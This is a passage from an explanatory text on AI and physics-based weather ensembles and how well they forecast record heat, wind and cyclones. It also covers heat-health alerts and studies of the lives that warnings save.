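An ensemble can also show how much worse a past summer could have been. Risser and colleagues studied June to August 2023 in this way, then the hottest northern summer on record. They used the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, an AI model trained on ERA5 for 1979–2016. They ran 29 separately trained copies of the network from 256 slightly different starting states each, for 7,424 members in total. The starting states differed by errors that had already grown fast in earlier short runs, so the members separated quickly.

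Risser and colleagues started a new ensemble on each of the 92 days of summer 2023 and used the temperatures ten days into each forecast. By then the members had had time to diverge but still depended on the real weather of 2023. This gave each member its own summer maximum temperature for every place on land. The team compared the maximum that one member in 1,000 exceeded with an estimate of the same level, extrapolated from about 50 members using extreme value statistics.

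Even ECMWF's 50-member ensemble produced a hotter maximum than the real one over 94% of land, often by more than 3 °C. A high share is expected, since the hottest of 50 equally plausible summers should be hotter than the real one about 98% of the time. Over the other 6% of land, the real summer was hotter than all 50 members. With 7,424 members, that share fell to 0.6%.

The large ensemble disagreed with the extrapolation in both directions:

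| Comparison at the 1-in-1,000 level | Result |
|---|---|
| Huge ensemble against extrapolation from 50 ECMWF members | Clearly hotter over 31% of land, typically by 1–3 °C; almost certainly no hotter over 41% |
| Huge ensemble against extrapolation from 58 of its own members | Hotter over 65% of land; on average by about 0.25 °C, in places by 4 °C |

The second row is the cleaner test of extrapolation because both sides come from the same AI model. It shows the slight cool bias mentioned earlier and some large local errors. The 90% uncertainty ranges were also slightly too narrow, containing the huge ensemble's value over only 85.5% of land. A planner who extrapolates to get one temperature for a power station could therefore be several degrees off, with no sign of the error in the fitted curve.

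The first row combines differences in the average with differences in the shape of the tail. Before any adjustment, the 50 ECMWF members and the 58 AI members had statistically similar distributions over only 22% of land. Once Risser and colleagues removed the difference in averages, that share rose to 97%. The two systems therefore differed mainly in the typical summer maximum they predicted for each place, and hardly at all in the shape of the tail. Where the huge ensemble was far hotter than ECMWF's, as in much of Greenland, Alaska and northern Russia, part of the gap may be an ordinary bias in one of the models.

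### Real possibilities or artefacts

The strongest evidence that the added heat is real is that the huge ensemble included temperatures that occurred in high latitudes, eastern China, northern Africa and Central America, which ECMWF's ensemble underestimated by several degrees. Station records from Greenland also support the temperatures that the AI model produced there. On average, the huge ensemble's spread matched its error at ten days.

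The huge ensemble's range was still too narrow in some places. If it were well calibrated, the real summer would have been hotter than all 7,424 members over about 0.013% of land. It was hotter over 0.6%, about 45 times as much. For ECMWF's 50 members, the share was only about three times the ideal. These ratios are rough because one season contains few independent heatwaves. They are evidence against the AI model exaggerating heat everywhere, although it could still do so in particular regions.

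Caution is also needed because the model receives no information about soil moisture, all 29 networks share one design, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a different AI model. A sequence of plausible weather maps can also be physically impossible. *Extremes on Rewind* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of AI model, which produces 66 hours of weather at once and can start from the ending, to generate 1,000 histories that finished in the 2021 heatwave. All 1,000 began hotter than reality, by up to 5.8 °C, and stayed hot, whereas the real heat built up quickly. Their winds became inconsistent with the pressure pattern, and the ratio of spread to error never exceeded 0.9.

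Lin and colleagues then asked the model to connect a Texas heatwave with a Texas freeze in 66 hours, and it did so without any sign that this was impossible. The test doesn't carry over directly to Risser and colleagues' ensemble, whose members run forward from real starting states and are therefore much more likely to be physically possible. But it shows why a map of extreme heat is, by itself, weak evidence that such heat could occur. Lin and colleagues propose starting a physics-based model from the same conditions to see whether it reaches the same extreme, a check that would suit both kinds of ensemble.

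Physics-based members can also forecast a worse heatwave than the one that occurs. In the three-day forecast for Vancouver in 2021, the three deadliest of 51 members averaged about 21 heat deaths, compared with the 16 estimated from the observed temperatures. A city that plans for the worst heat in its records is therefore planning for only one of the outcomes that were possible. The hottest members of a huge ensemble are useful scenarios for such planning even where their exact probabilities are uncertain, but a daily warning also needs the probabilities.

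### How a heat-health alert uses likelihood and impact

England's heat-health alerts show how a warning system can take account of nights, duration and probability. Until 2023, each region had fixed temperature thresholds, which for London were 32 °C by day and 18 °C by night. Health services received an alert to prepare when there was at least a 60% chance of temperatures passing both thresholds on two consecutive days and the night between them.

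Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble for London pass the first day's threshold, eight the night's and seven the second day's. If only five pass all three, the chance of the whole event is 50%, which is below the old rule's 60% trigger for an alert. That trigger is also high for an event that kills people. By the cost-loss rule, it suits only measures that cost more than half of the loss they prevent.

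In June 2023 the UK Health Security Agency and the Met Office replaced the fixed trigger with a grid that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Meteorologists supply the forecast, and health officials judge what it would mean for patients, hospitals and care homes. Each region's alert is yellow, amber or red. Yellow mainly concerns people who are already vulnerable, amber means the whole health service is likely to be affected, and red means a danger to life even for healthy people.

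A yellow alert can mean a high chance of minor harm or a low chance of severe harm. Suppose one forecast gives an 80% chance of heat that would kill 25 people, and another a 10% chance of heat that would kill 200. Both have an expected toll of 20 deaths, but they need different responses. The first calls for routine care of vulnerable patients now, and the second for plans that a hospital can activate quickly if the next forecast is worse. Staff need to see the likelihood and the impact as well as the colour. An ensemble with too little spread might understate the 10% chance, and there might then be no alert.

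### Lives saved, and the cost of forecast errors

The number of lives alerts save is hard to measure because alerts go out on the days when the most people would die anyway. Ebi, Teisberg and colleagues (2004), in *Heat Watch/Warning Systems Save Lives*, estimated that Philadelphia's system saved 117 lives over 1995–1998, or about 2.6 for each warning day and each of the three days after it. Weinberger, Zanobetti and colleagues (2018) compared days of similar heat with and without alerts in 20 US cities and found no clear reduction in deaths overall, though Philadelphia again showed a benefit. The 20-city result is the better guide to what an alert achieves on its own. Philadelphia backed its warnings with a telephone line, home visits and other services, which may explain why it did better.

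Forecasts affect deaths even when no agency issues an alert, because people use them to plan their day. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, compared US deaths with temperature forecasts over twelve years. More people died when the forecast was too mild, but deaths did not fall when it was too extreme. Forecasts that are right on average can therefore still lead to extra deaths. Suppose a forecast is 3 °C too cool on half of all hot days, causing four extra deaths each time, and 3 °C too hot on the other half, preventing none. The forecast is unbiased, but it leads to an average of two extra deaths per hot day.

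Shrader and colleagues estimated that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States, from heat and cold together. They studied forecasts of a single temperature, so their estimate doesn't measure how many lives good probability forecasts would save. But underforecasting heat does more harm than overforecasting it, which gives health services a reason to plan for temperatures above the ensemble mean. In 2021, many forecast highs in the last days before the peak were still 1–3 °C too low.

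## Forecasting events beyond the historical record

Many forecasts of the 2021 heatwave were a few degrees too low, even in the last days before the peak. Critics of AI weather models expect such errors to become routine. They argue that warming produces conditions absent from the past decades these models learn from, and that neural networks do badly outside the range of their training data, so AI forecasts will fail when people need them most.

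AI weather models learn only from past data. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were trained on data that start in 1979 and end between 2017 and 2021, depending on the version. The WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022, which matter most below, came from a version trained on data up to 2021.

The claim about unseen conditions is true of individual places but less clearly true of the planet. The United Kingdom had never recorded 40 °C before July 2022, but Seville often does, so global training data include many afternoons that hot but no example of English weather leading to that temperature. The argument therefore depends mainly on how well neural networks apply what they learned in one place or climate to another.

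### Single AI forecasts of records

The main evidence that AI models forecast record-breaking events badly comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues' *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 for 1979–2017. They then collected every case over land in 2020 that broke one of these records, and compared the forecasts of the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with those of HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run.

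Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over all cases, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The same was true in 2018. The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit near the old record. They tended to miss the same records, so agreement between several AI models is weak evidence that a record won't be broken.

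Zhang and colleagues define "outside the training data" as one variable going beyond its previous range at one place. A looser definition, which counts any day outside the region spanned by past days, would be useless here because the atmosphere has so many variables that almost every new day would qualify. AI models forecast most of those days well, so being outside that region doesn't make a forecast fail.

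To address the objection that picking cases by their outcome is unfair, they also compared only the cases in which both HRES and the version of GraphCast fine-tuned on ECMWF's analyses had forecast a record. HRES still performed better. They expect probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble because these models learn from the same ERA5 data, but they tested only single forecasts.

### Taking the strong cyclones out of the training data

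Testing a model on ordinary records can't show why it fails. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) came closer to identifying the cause in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an earlier Nvidia model, some on all the data and some on data without strong cyclones, then tested them on very strong storms.

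The version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean could not forecast the strongest storms, although it was about as good as the others on everyday weather. Versions trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin kept some skill in that basin. The network evidently applied what it learned from storms in one ocean to storms in another, but it did not extrapolate from weak storms to very strong ones. Because only the training data differed, this is better evidence about extrapolation than a comparison between two unrelated models, but it concerns one older model that gives a single forecast.

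Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because past extremes elsewhere had comparable dynamics. Models like GraphCast can forecast an event much more easily when it is unprecedented only locally than when nothing like it has happened anywhere.

### Forecasts that resemble an earlier climate

AI weather models can also be slightly too cold on ordinary days because most of their training data come from a cooler period. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, compared forecasts from FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather with ERA5 over land for the five northern winters from 2020–21 to 2024–25. Both models were too cold on average, and their forecast temperatures looked most like those of 15–20 years earlier. In the eastern United States the lag was 20–25 years.

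The bias was largest among the hottest forecasts. The table gives it nine days ahead.

| Model | All forecasts | Hottest 10% | Coldest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | −0.45 °C | −0.91 °C | About 0 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.07 °C | −0.34 °C | +0.12 °C |

Landsberg and Barnes think that the models had too few examples of modern heat. The figures also have a simpler explanation, which is that a model trained towards the mean makes hot days too cool and cold days too warm. This alone produces the pattern in both rows, where the biases at the hot and cold ends lie at roughly equal distances on either side of the overall bias. FourCastNet's overall bias of −0.45 °C needs another cause, plausibly a pull towards the older climate. Part of it may come from starting the forecasts from American analyses but comparing them with ERA5.

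A model that receives carbon dioxide levels as an input has the problem too. Landsberg and Barnes ran ACE2, a climate model from the Allen Institute for AI, through 1996–2010, years its developers had left out of training. The winters it simulated were 0.35 °C too cold, and the error was largest in the regions that had warmed fastest.

### Starting from a warmer world

*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* provides a more direct test, using ten-day forecasts started on every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049 that is 2.9 °C warmer than pre-industrial times and about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. Errors in 2049 were about as large as in 2023, but the forecasts drifted colder, by 0.04 °C a day in AIFS and 0.07 °C a day in Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather already cools by 0.03 °C a day in the present climate, so the warmer climate added about the same drift to both models.

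In forecasts from 2049, GraphCast's global average temperature stayed steady only because warming over the tropical oceans offset cooling over land. In forecasts from 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by about 0.3 °C in ten days. Cooling from a warm start and warming from a cold one suggests that the models drift towards their training climate. The cooling over land was also strongest where 2049 differed most from 2023, which is consistent with this.

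A drift of 0.04 °C a day is a modest problem for a forecast a few days ahead. After five days, the forecast is 0.2 °C too cold. With a spread of 3 °C, that lowers the chance of an event 2 standard deviations above the mean from 2.3% to 1.9%. A regional cold drift of 1 °C in five days would matter more, lowering the same chance to 1.0%.

The effect of added warming may fade faster in rain forecasts. In *WIND*, Aich, Fürst and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to rerun the storm that flooded western Germany in July 2021. They added 2 °C of warming and 14% more moisture to the starting state and produced 50 members for the next 24 hours. Peak rain in the flooded region rose by 7.0% on average. When they forced the model to keep global average temperature and moisture at the raised levels throughout, peak rain rose by 13.9%.

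The unforced model therefore lost half of the signal in one day. But a real warmer climate wouldn't produce a uniform layer of extra warmth and moisture, so part of the loss may come from the model removing something artificial. The close match between 13.9% and the 14% that theory predicts is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Aich and colleagues had put the 14% into the moisture. They present the single storm as a proof of concept.

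### Why a mean and a single run give different records

In October 2026 two groups replied to the case against AI models. Both argue that a single AI forecast of the mean can't be compared with a single run of a physics-based model, and that a fair test would compare ensembles.

Suppose that on each of 100 days the best possible forecast is a bell curve with a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the old record is 38 °C. Temperatures exceed the old record on about 16 of those days. A perfect forecast of the mean is 36 °C every day, so it never predicts a record. A single run that behaves like one more ensemble member predicts a record on about 16 days, but only two or three of those predictions fall on days when the old record is exceeded. Counting predicted records therefore makes the single run look realistic and the mean look unable to predict extremes, although the two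 contain the same information. Anyone who knew the spread could calculate the correct 16% chance from the mean.

This explains why AI models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on record days. In the example, record days average 39.1 °C, and the mean forecast is 3.1 °C too cool on them. A single run is also 3.1 °C too cool on average, because its random departures from the mean are unrelated to the real ones, and its typical error is larger than that of the mean forecast. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage over the AI models, such as a finer grid, a better starting state or being scored against a reference that favoured it.

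The replies also have to account for errors that grow with the margin of the record. As described earlier, Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that selecting by outcome can cause this in a perfect mean forecast. The size of the effect depends on how predictable the weather is. With bell curves, the average shortfall on days that reach a temperature $y$ is

$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\,(y-m)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the forecast errors and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the local climate. Two days ahead, $s$ is about 1 °C. In a city where $\sigma$ is 4 °C, each extra degree of heat adds only 0.06 °C to the shortfall. In the tropics, where $\sigma$ might be 1.5 °C, it adds 0.44 °C. Selection could therefore produce much of the growth in tropical records but little of it in a place like London, and the two-day forecasts that Zhang and colleagues plotted mix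 both.

### The same records with a different reference

Zhang and colleagues scored most AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, as is usual. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives the typical error of two-day forecasts on heat records in ERA5.

| Forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
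|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

All three AI models beat HRES when scored against one analysis and lose when scored against the other, on the same forecasts and days. At a two-day lead time, the choice of analysis changes HRES's score more than any difference between the models. The ranking also flipped when the comparison included only cases in which both an AI model and HRES had forecast heat records. Zhang and colleagues' result for heat is therefore much weaker, but it still has some support because HRES also beat the fine-tuned GraphCast when both were scored against the operational analysis.

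For wind, by contrast, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records, regardless of which datasets were used to define the records and measure the errors. Models trained to minimize squared error smooth out sharp peaks in wind, and by ten days FuXi predicted only 38 wind records over land, compared with 4,681 for HRES. Both sides of the dispute therefore agree that single AI forecasts underestimate record winds.

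### Ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts for all land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They set the thresholds beforehand from ERA5 data for 1979–2017, separately for each place, month and hour, so a warm January night can count as a record. They checked the forecasts against the operational analysis. The table covers only records. Its last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and a ratio above 1 in the last column means the ensemble gave records too little probability.

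| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score over IFS-ENS | Observed records ÷ forecast records |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| IFS-ENS with EMOS correction | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast (operational) | 11–21% | 21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The ranges in the first column cover different lead times. They should be compared with the results expected from a perfect ensemble, because even a perfect ensemble misses some records. A record about 3 standard deviations above the climate mean will exceed all 50 members of a perfect ensemble about 8% of the time when the ensemble spread is a quarter of the climate's standard deviation, and about 22% of the time when it is half. The two AI ensembles are roughly where a good ensemble should be, and IFS-ENS is far from it.

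A low miss rate isn't enough to judge a forecast. The EMOS-corrected ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but partly because it gave records too much probability everywhere. WeatherNext 2's result is stronger because its probabilities matched the observed frequency.

The AI ensembles' advantage for hot extremes shrank with lead time, from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days. It also varied by region. For records, WeatherNext 2 was about 31% better than IFS-ENS in Asia but only 9–12% better in Australia and the southern midlatitudes, where GenCast had almost no advantage.

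### London, Paris and Brussels, 19 July 2022

During the July 2022 heatwave, temperatures in all three cities were above their 1979–2017 records at midday UTC on 19 July. Four and a half days earlier, every ensemble had forecast a similar range of temperatures for London. As the day approached, the physics-based IFS-ENS became more confident but less accurate. Its members converged below the temperature London would reach, and none was high enough at either 36 or 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, kept a substantial share of their probability near the observed temperature.

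In Paris the range of every ensemble included the outcome, but the AI ensembles converged on it earlier. In Brussels the AI ensembles were too hot at first but later became accurate, while IFS-ENS was too cool throughout, even after EMOS correction. One hot afternoon in three neighbouring cities is effectively a single event, so it illustrates the global figures but adds little evidence to them.

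### Further and further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how forecast skill changes with the margin by which a record is broken, measured in standard deviations of the local monthly maximum. They compared IFS-ENS with four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, a small version of GenCast and the newer U-Cast. They scored the forecasts over land in 2022 with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using ERA5 as the truth. The table gives the range of improvement over IFS-ENS across the four AI ensembles for heat.

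| Threshold for heat | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The old record | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| 2 standard deviations above the old record | 55–62% | 26–46% |

For wind, the gains shrank as the margin beyond the record grew. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 16% better than IFS-ENS at the old record. Ten days ahead and 2 standard deviations beyond the record, it was 5% worse, and its Brier score was 21% worse. ArchesWeatherGen outperformed IFS-ENS at every margin, while the small GenCast underperformed it at every margin. The heat results therefore don't support the argument that AI models fail beyond the record, and the wind results partly support it.

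The growing advantage on heat is less impressive than it looks, because IFS-ENS gave the most extreme heat over eight times as much probability as was warranted. A model could beat it by a wide margin just by predicting such heat less often. Van Velthoven and colleagues split the scores and found that, in two-day forecasts, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the old record came from days when no record fell. On days when a record did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of IFS-ENS, and 18% worse when the record was beaten by 2 standard deviations.

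Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, and it saves money for anyone who acts on small probabilities. Recognising that a record is about to be broken is a different skill, and forecasts of cold give better evidence of it. In cases where the most extreme cold occurred, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted error was 0.38 °C, half that of IFS-ENS.

### How well the replies stand up

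Both replies rely on a single year, 2022. It was the third consecutive La Niña year, and La Niña cools the equatorial Pacific, which may be why few heat records fell near the equator. WeatherNext 2's training data also end just before 2022, so the test provides little evidence about how a model performs after several years without an update. The small GenCast results offer some reassurance, because its training data end in 2018 and it still beat IFS-ENS on heat and cold records at every lead time.

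IFS-ENS has also changed since 2022, when its grid was about twice as coarse as it is now. A finer grid resolves mountains and coasts better, and mountains were among the places where the AI ensembles gained most, so the current version could close part of the gap.

The choice of reference data matters as much here as it did for single forecasts. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the operational AI ensembles mostly lost their advantage on records, and IFS-ENS had the better Brier score three days ahead. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat IFS-ENS against ERA5 but did worst against the operational analysis.

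To settle the dispute, the forecasts were scored against records from 5,778 weather stations, with each station's thresholds set from its own history. WeatherNext 2 improved on the Brier score of IFS-ENS by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and the operational GenCast improved on it by 7% and 16%. The first lead time falls mostly at night and the second mostly during the day. Neither AI ensemble was trained directly on station readings, so this is the best evidence in the dispute, and it favours the AI ensembles.

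Half of the station records were above every AI member, and 62–63% were above every IFS-ENS member. Much of this shortfall comes from the mismatch between stations and grid cells, which local correction can reduce. Without that correction, an ensemble that shows no chance of a record at a station is not good evidence that a record won't occur there.

Neither reply covers cyclones. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, partly because there are so few cases. The 2025 comparison by Chalumeau and colleagues, described earlier, covered only a few dozen storms and did not test forecasts of unprecedented ones. ERA5 also understates cyclone winds, so a model trained on it has few realistic examples of the strongest storms to learn from.

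### A temperature just past the local record

Claims that AI models can or can't forecast unprecedented events may refer to three different abilities. The least demanding is skill in forecasting weather slightly beyond what one place has recorded. The evidence for this skill is good for heat over land, up to about five days ahead. Two independent groups found it, the forecast probabilities match the frequencies when the reference data suit the model, and the ranking also holds against weather station data.

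This is also consistent with what the experiments on cyclones and the Dubai rain suggest. A new July record in London usually needs a combination of pressure pattern, dry soil and southerly wind that the training data contain for other places or months, so the network only has to apply it in a new setting.

The number of cases available for checking forecasts falls quickly as the margin above the old record grows. In the coarse-grid data for 2022, ERA5 has 5,129 land cases beyond the old heat record, of which 610 beat it by at least one standard deviation, 28 by two, and 4 by two and a half. A health service can reasonably use a WeatherNext 2 probability for a temperature a degree or so above the old record, but a probability for 5 °C above it is an extrapolation that nobody has checked against enough cases. For wind, a forecaster should compare several ensembles even at the old record.

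### An event unlike any in the archive

Most of the evidence is against the claim that AI models can forecast events with no counterpart anywhere in their training data. The clearest case is the FourCastNet experiment, in which a network trained without any strong storms failed to forecast them. AI forecasts of the 2021 heatwave were about as good as ECMWF's at lead times of up to a week, but they don't contradict this, because similar heat had already occurred elsewhere, though not in western Canada.

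It is unknown whether a modern AI ensemble would fail in the same way. Learning a whole distribution avoids the smoothing that limits a mean forecast, but it doesn't supply examples missing from the data. Wessel and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment by retraining models without certain extremes. The models could also be tested on large sets of climate simulations or on rare event simulations, which contain extremes that have never happened.

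Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show in *Gray Swan Factory* how easily an ensemble can miss an event beyond the historical record. They used NeuralGCM, which solves physical equations for the large-scale flow, and began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in September 2022. They repeatedly adjusted the starting state and found small changes that made the storm turn west towards the US coast within two days, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy, and to 929 hPa in a higher-resolution version of the model.

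They then ran 1,000 members with random temperature changes of the same average size. None came close to that storm in position or strength, so a forecaster who estimated its probability by counting members would have put it at zero.

The true probability of the storm found by Hakim and Agrawal's search may still have been too low to worry about. The storm depended on a pool of cold air aloft that was near the limit of 60 years of balloon measurements over Virginia, and the search was designed to find the one rare combination that worked. Hakim and Agrawal say that their method gives no probability, but suggest estimating it from the chance of a hurricane meeting such a cold pool. The model's coarse grid also can't resolve a hurricane's core. The method is useful for deciding what an evacuation plan should be able to handle, which is a separate task from issuing tomorrow's warning.

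Physics-based models have an advantage in principle because their equations are not limited to the range of past events, but they also missed Hurricane Otis and the temperatures in London. Zhang and colleagues recommend funding and running both kinds of model in parallel. This is sound advice for unprecedented events because the two kinds are likely to fail for different reasons.

### A climate several degrees warmer

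Skill in a much warmer climate matters more for climate projections than for weather forecasts. Each new forecast starts from the current atmosphere, so slow drift has little time to build up, whereas a climate simulation runs for decades without being reset to observations. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* sets two minimum requirements for AI models used for climate projections. Drivers such as greenhouse gases must be explicit inputs that researchers can vary one at a time, and developers must test the model on conditions outside its training data. ACE2's cold winters show that including carbon dioxide as an input is not enough.

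Forecasting centres can limit the problem by updating their models. In the 2023 forecasts described above, AIFS and GraphCast had almost no average bias after ten days, while Pangu-Weather's forecasts grew steadily colder. Developers had fine-tuned the first two on recent ECMWF data, which probably helped, although the designs also differ in other ways. Retraining on a longer archive would help less, because most of the data would still be old. Zhang and colleagues propose adding simulated weather from warmer climates to the training data, which would give a network examples of heat that has not happened yet. The quality of these examples would depend on the accuracy of the climate models, which have underestimated how fast the hottest days are warming in north-western Europe.

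None of these experiments tested whether the spread of an AI ensemble stays reliable in a warmer climate. The forecasts from 2049 were single runs, and the rerun of the German storm had no real outcome to compare with. A feasible test would start AI ensemble forecasts on many days of a simulated warmer climate, treat the rest of the simulation as the truth, and compare the ratio of spread to error and the frequency of extremes with those of forecasts from the present climate. The test would have to cover the tail as well as average temperature, because an ensemble could pass on the average and still be overconfident about the hottest days.
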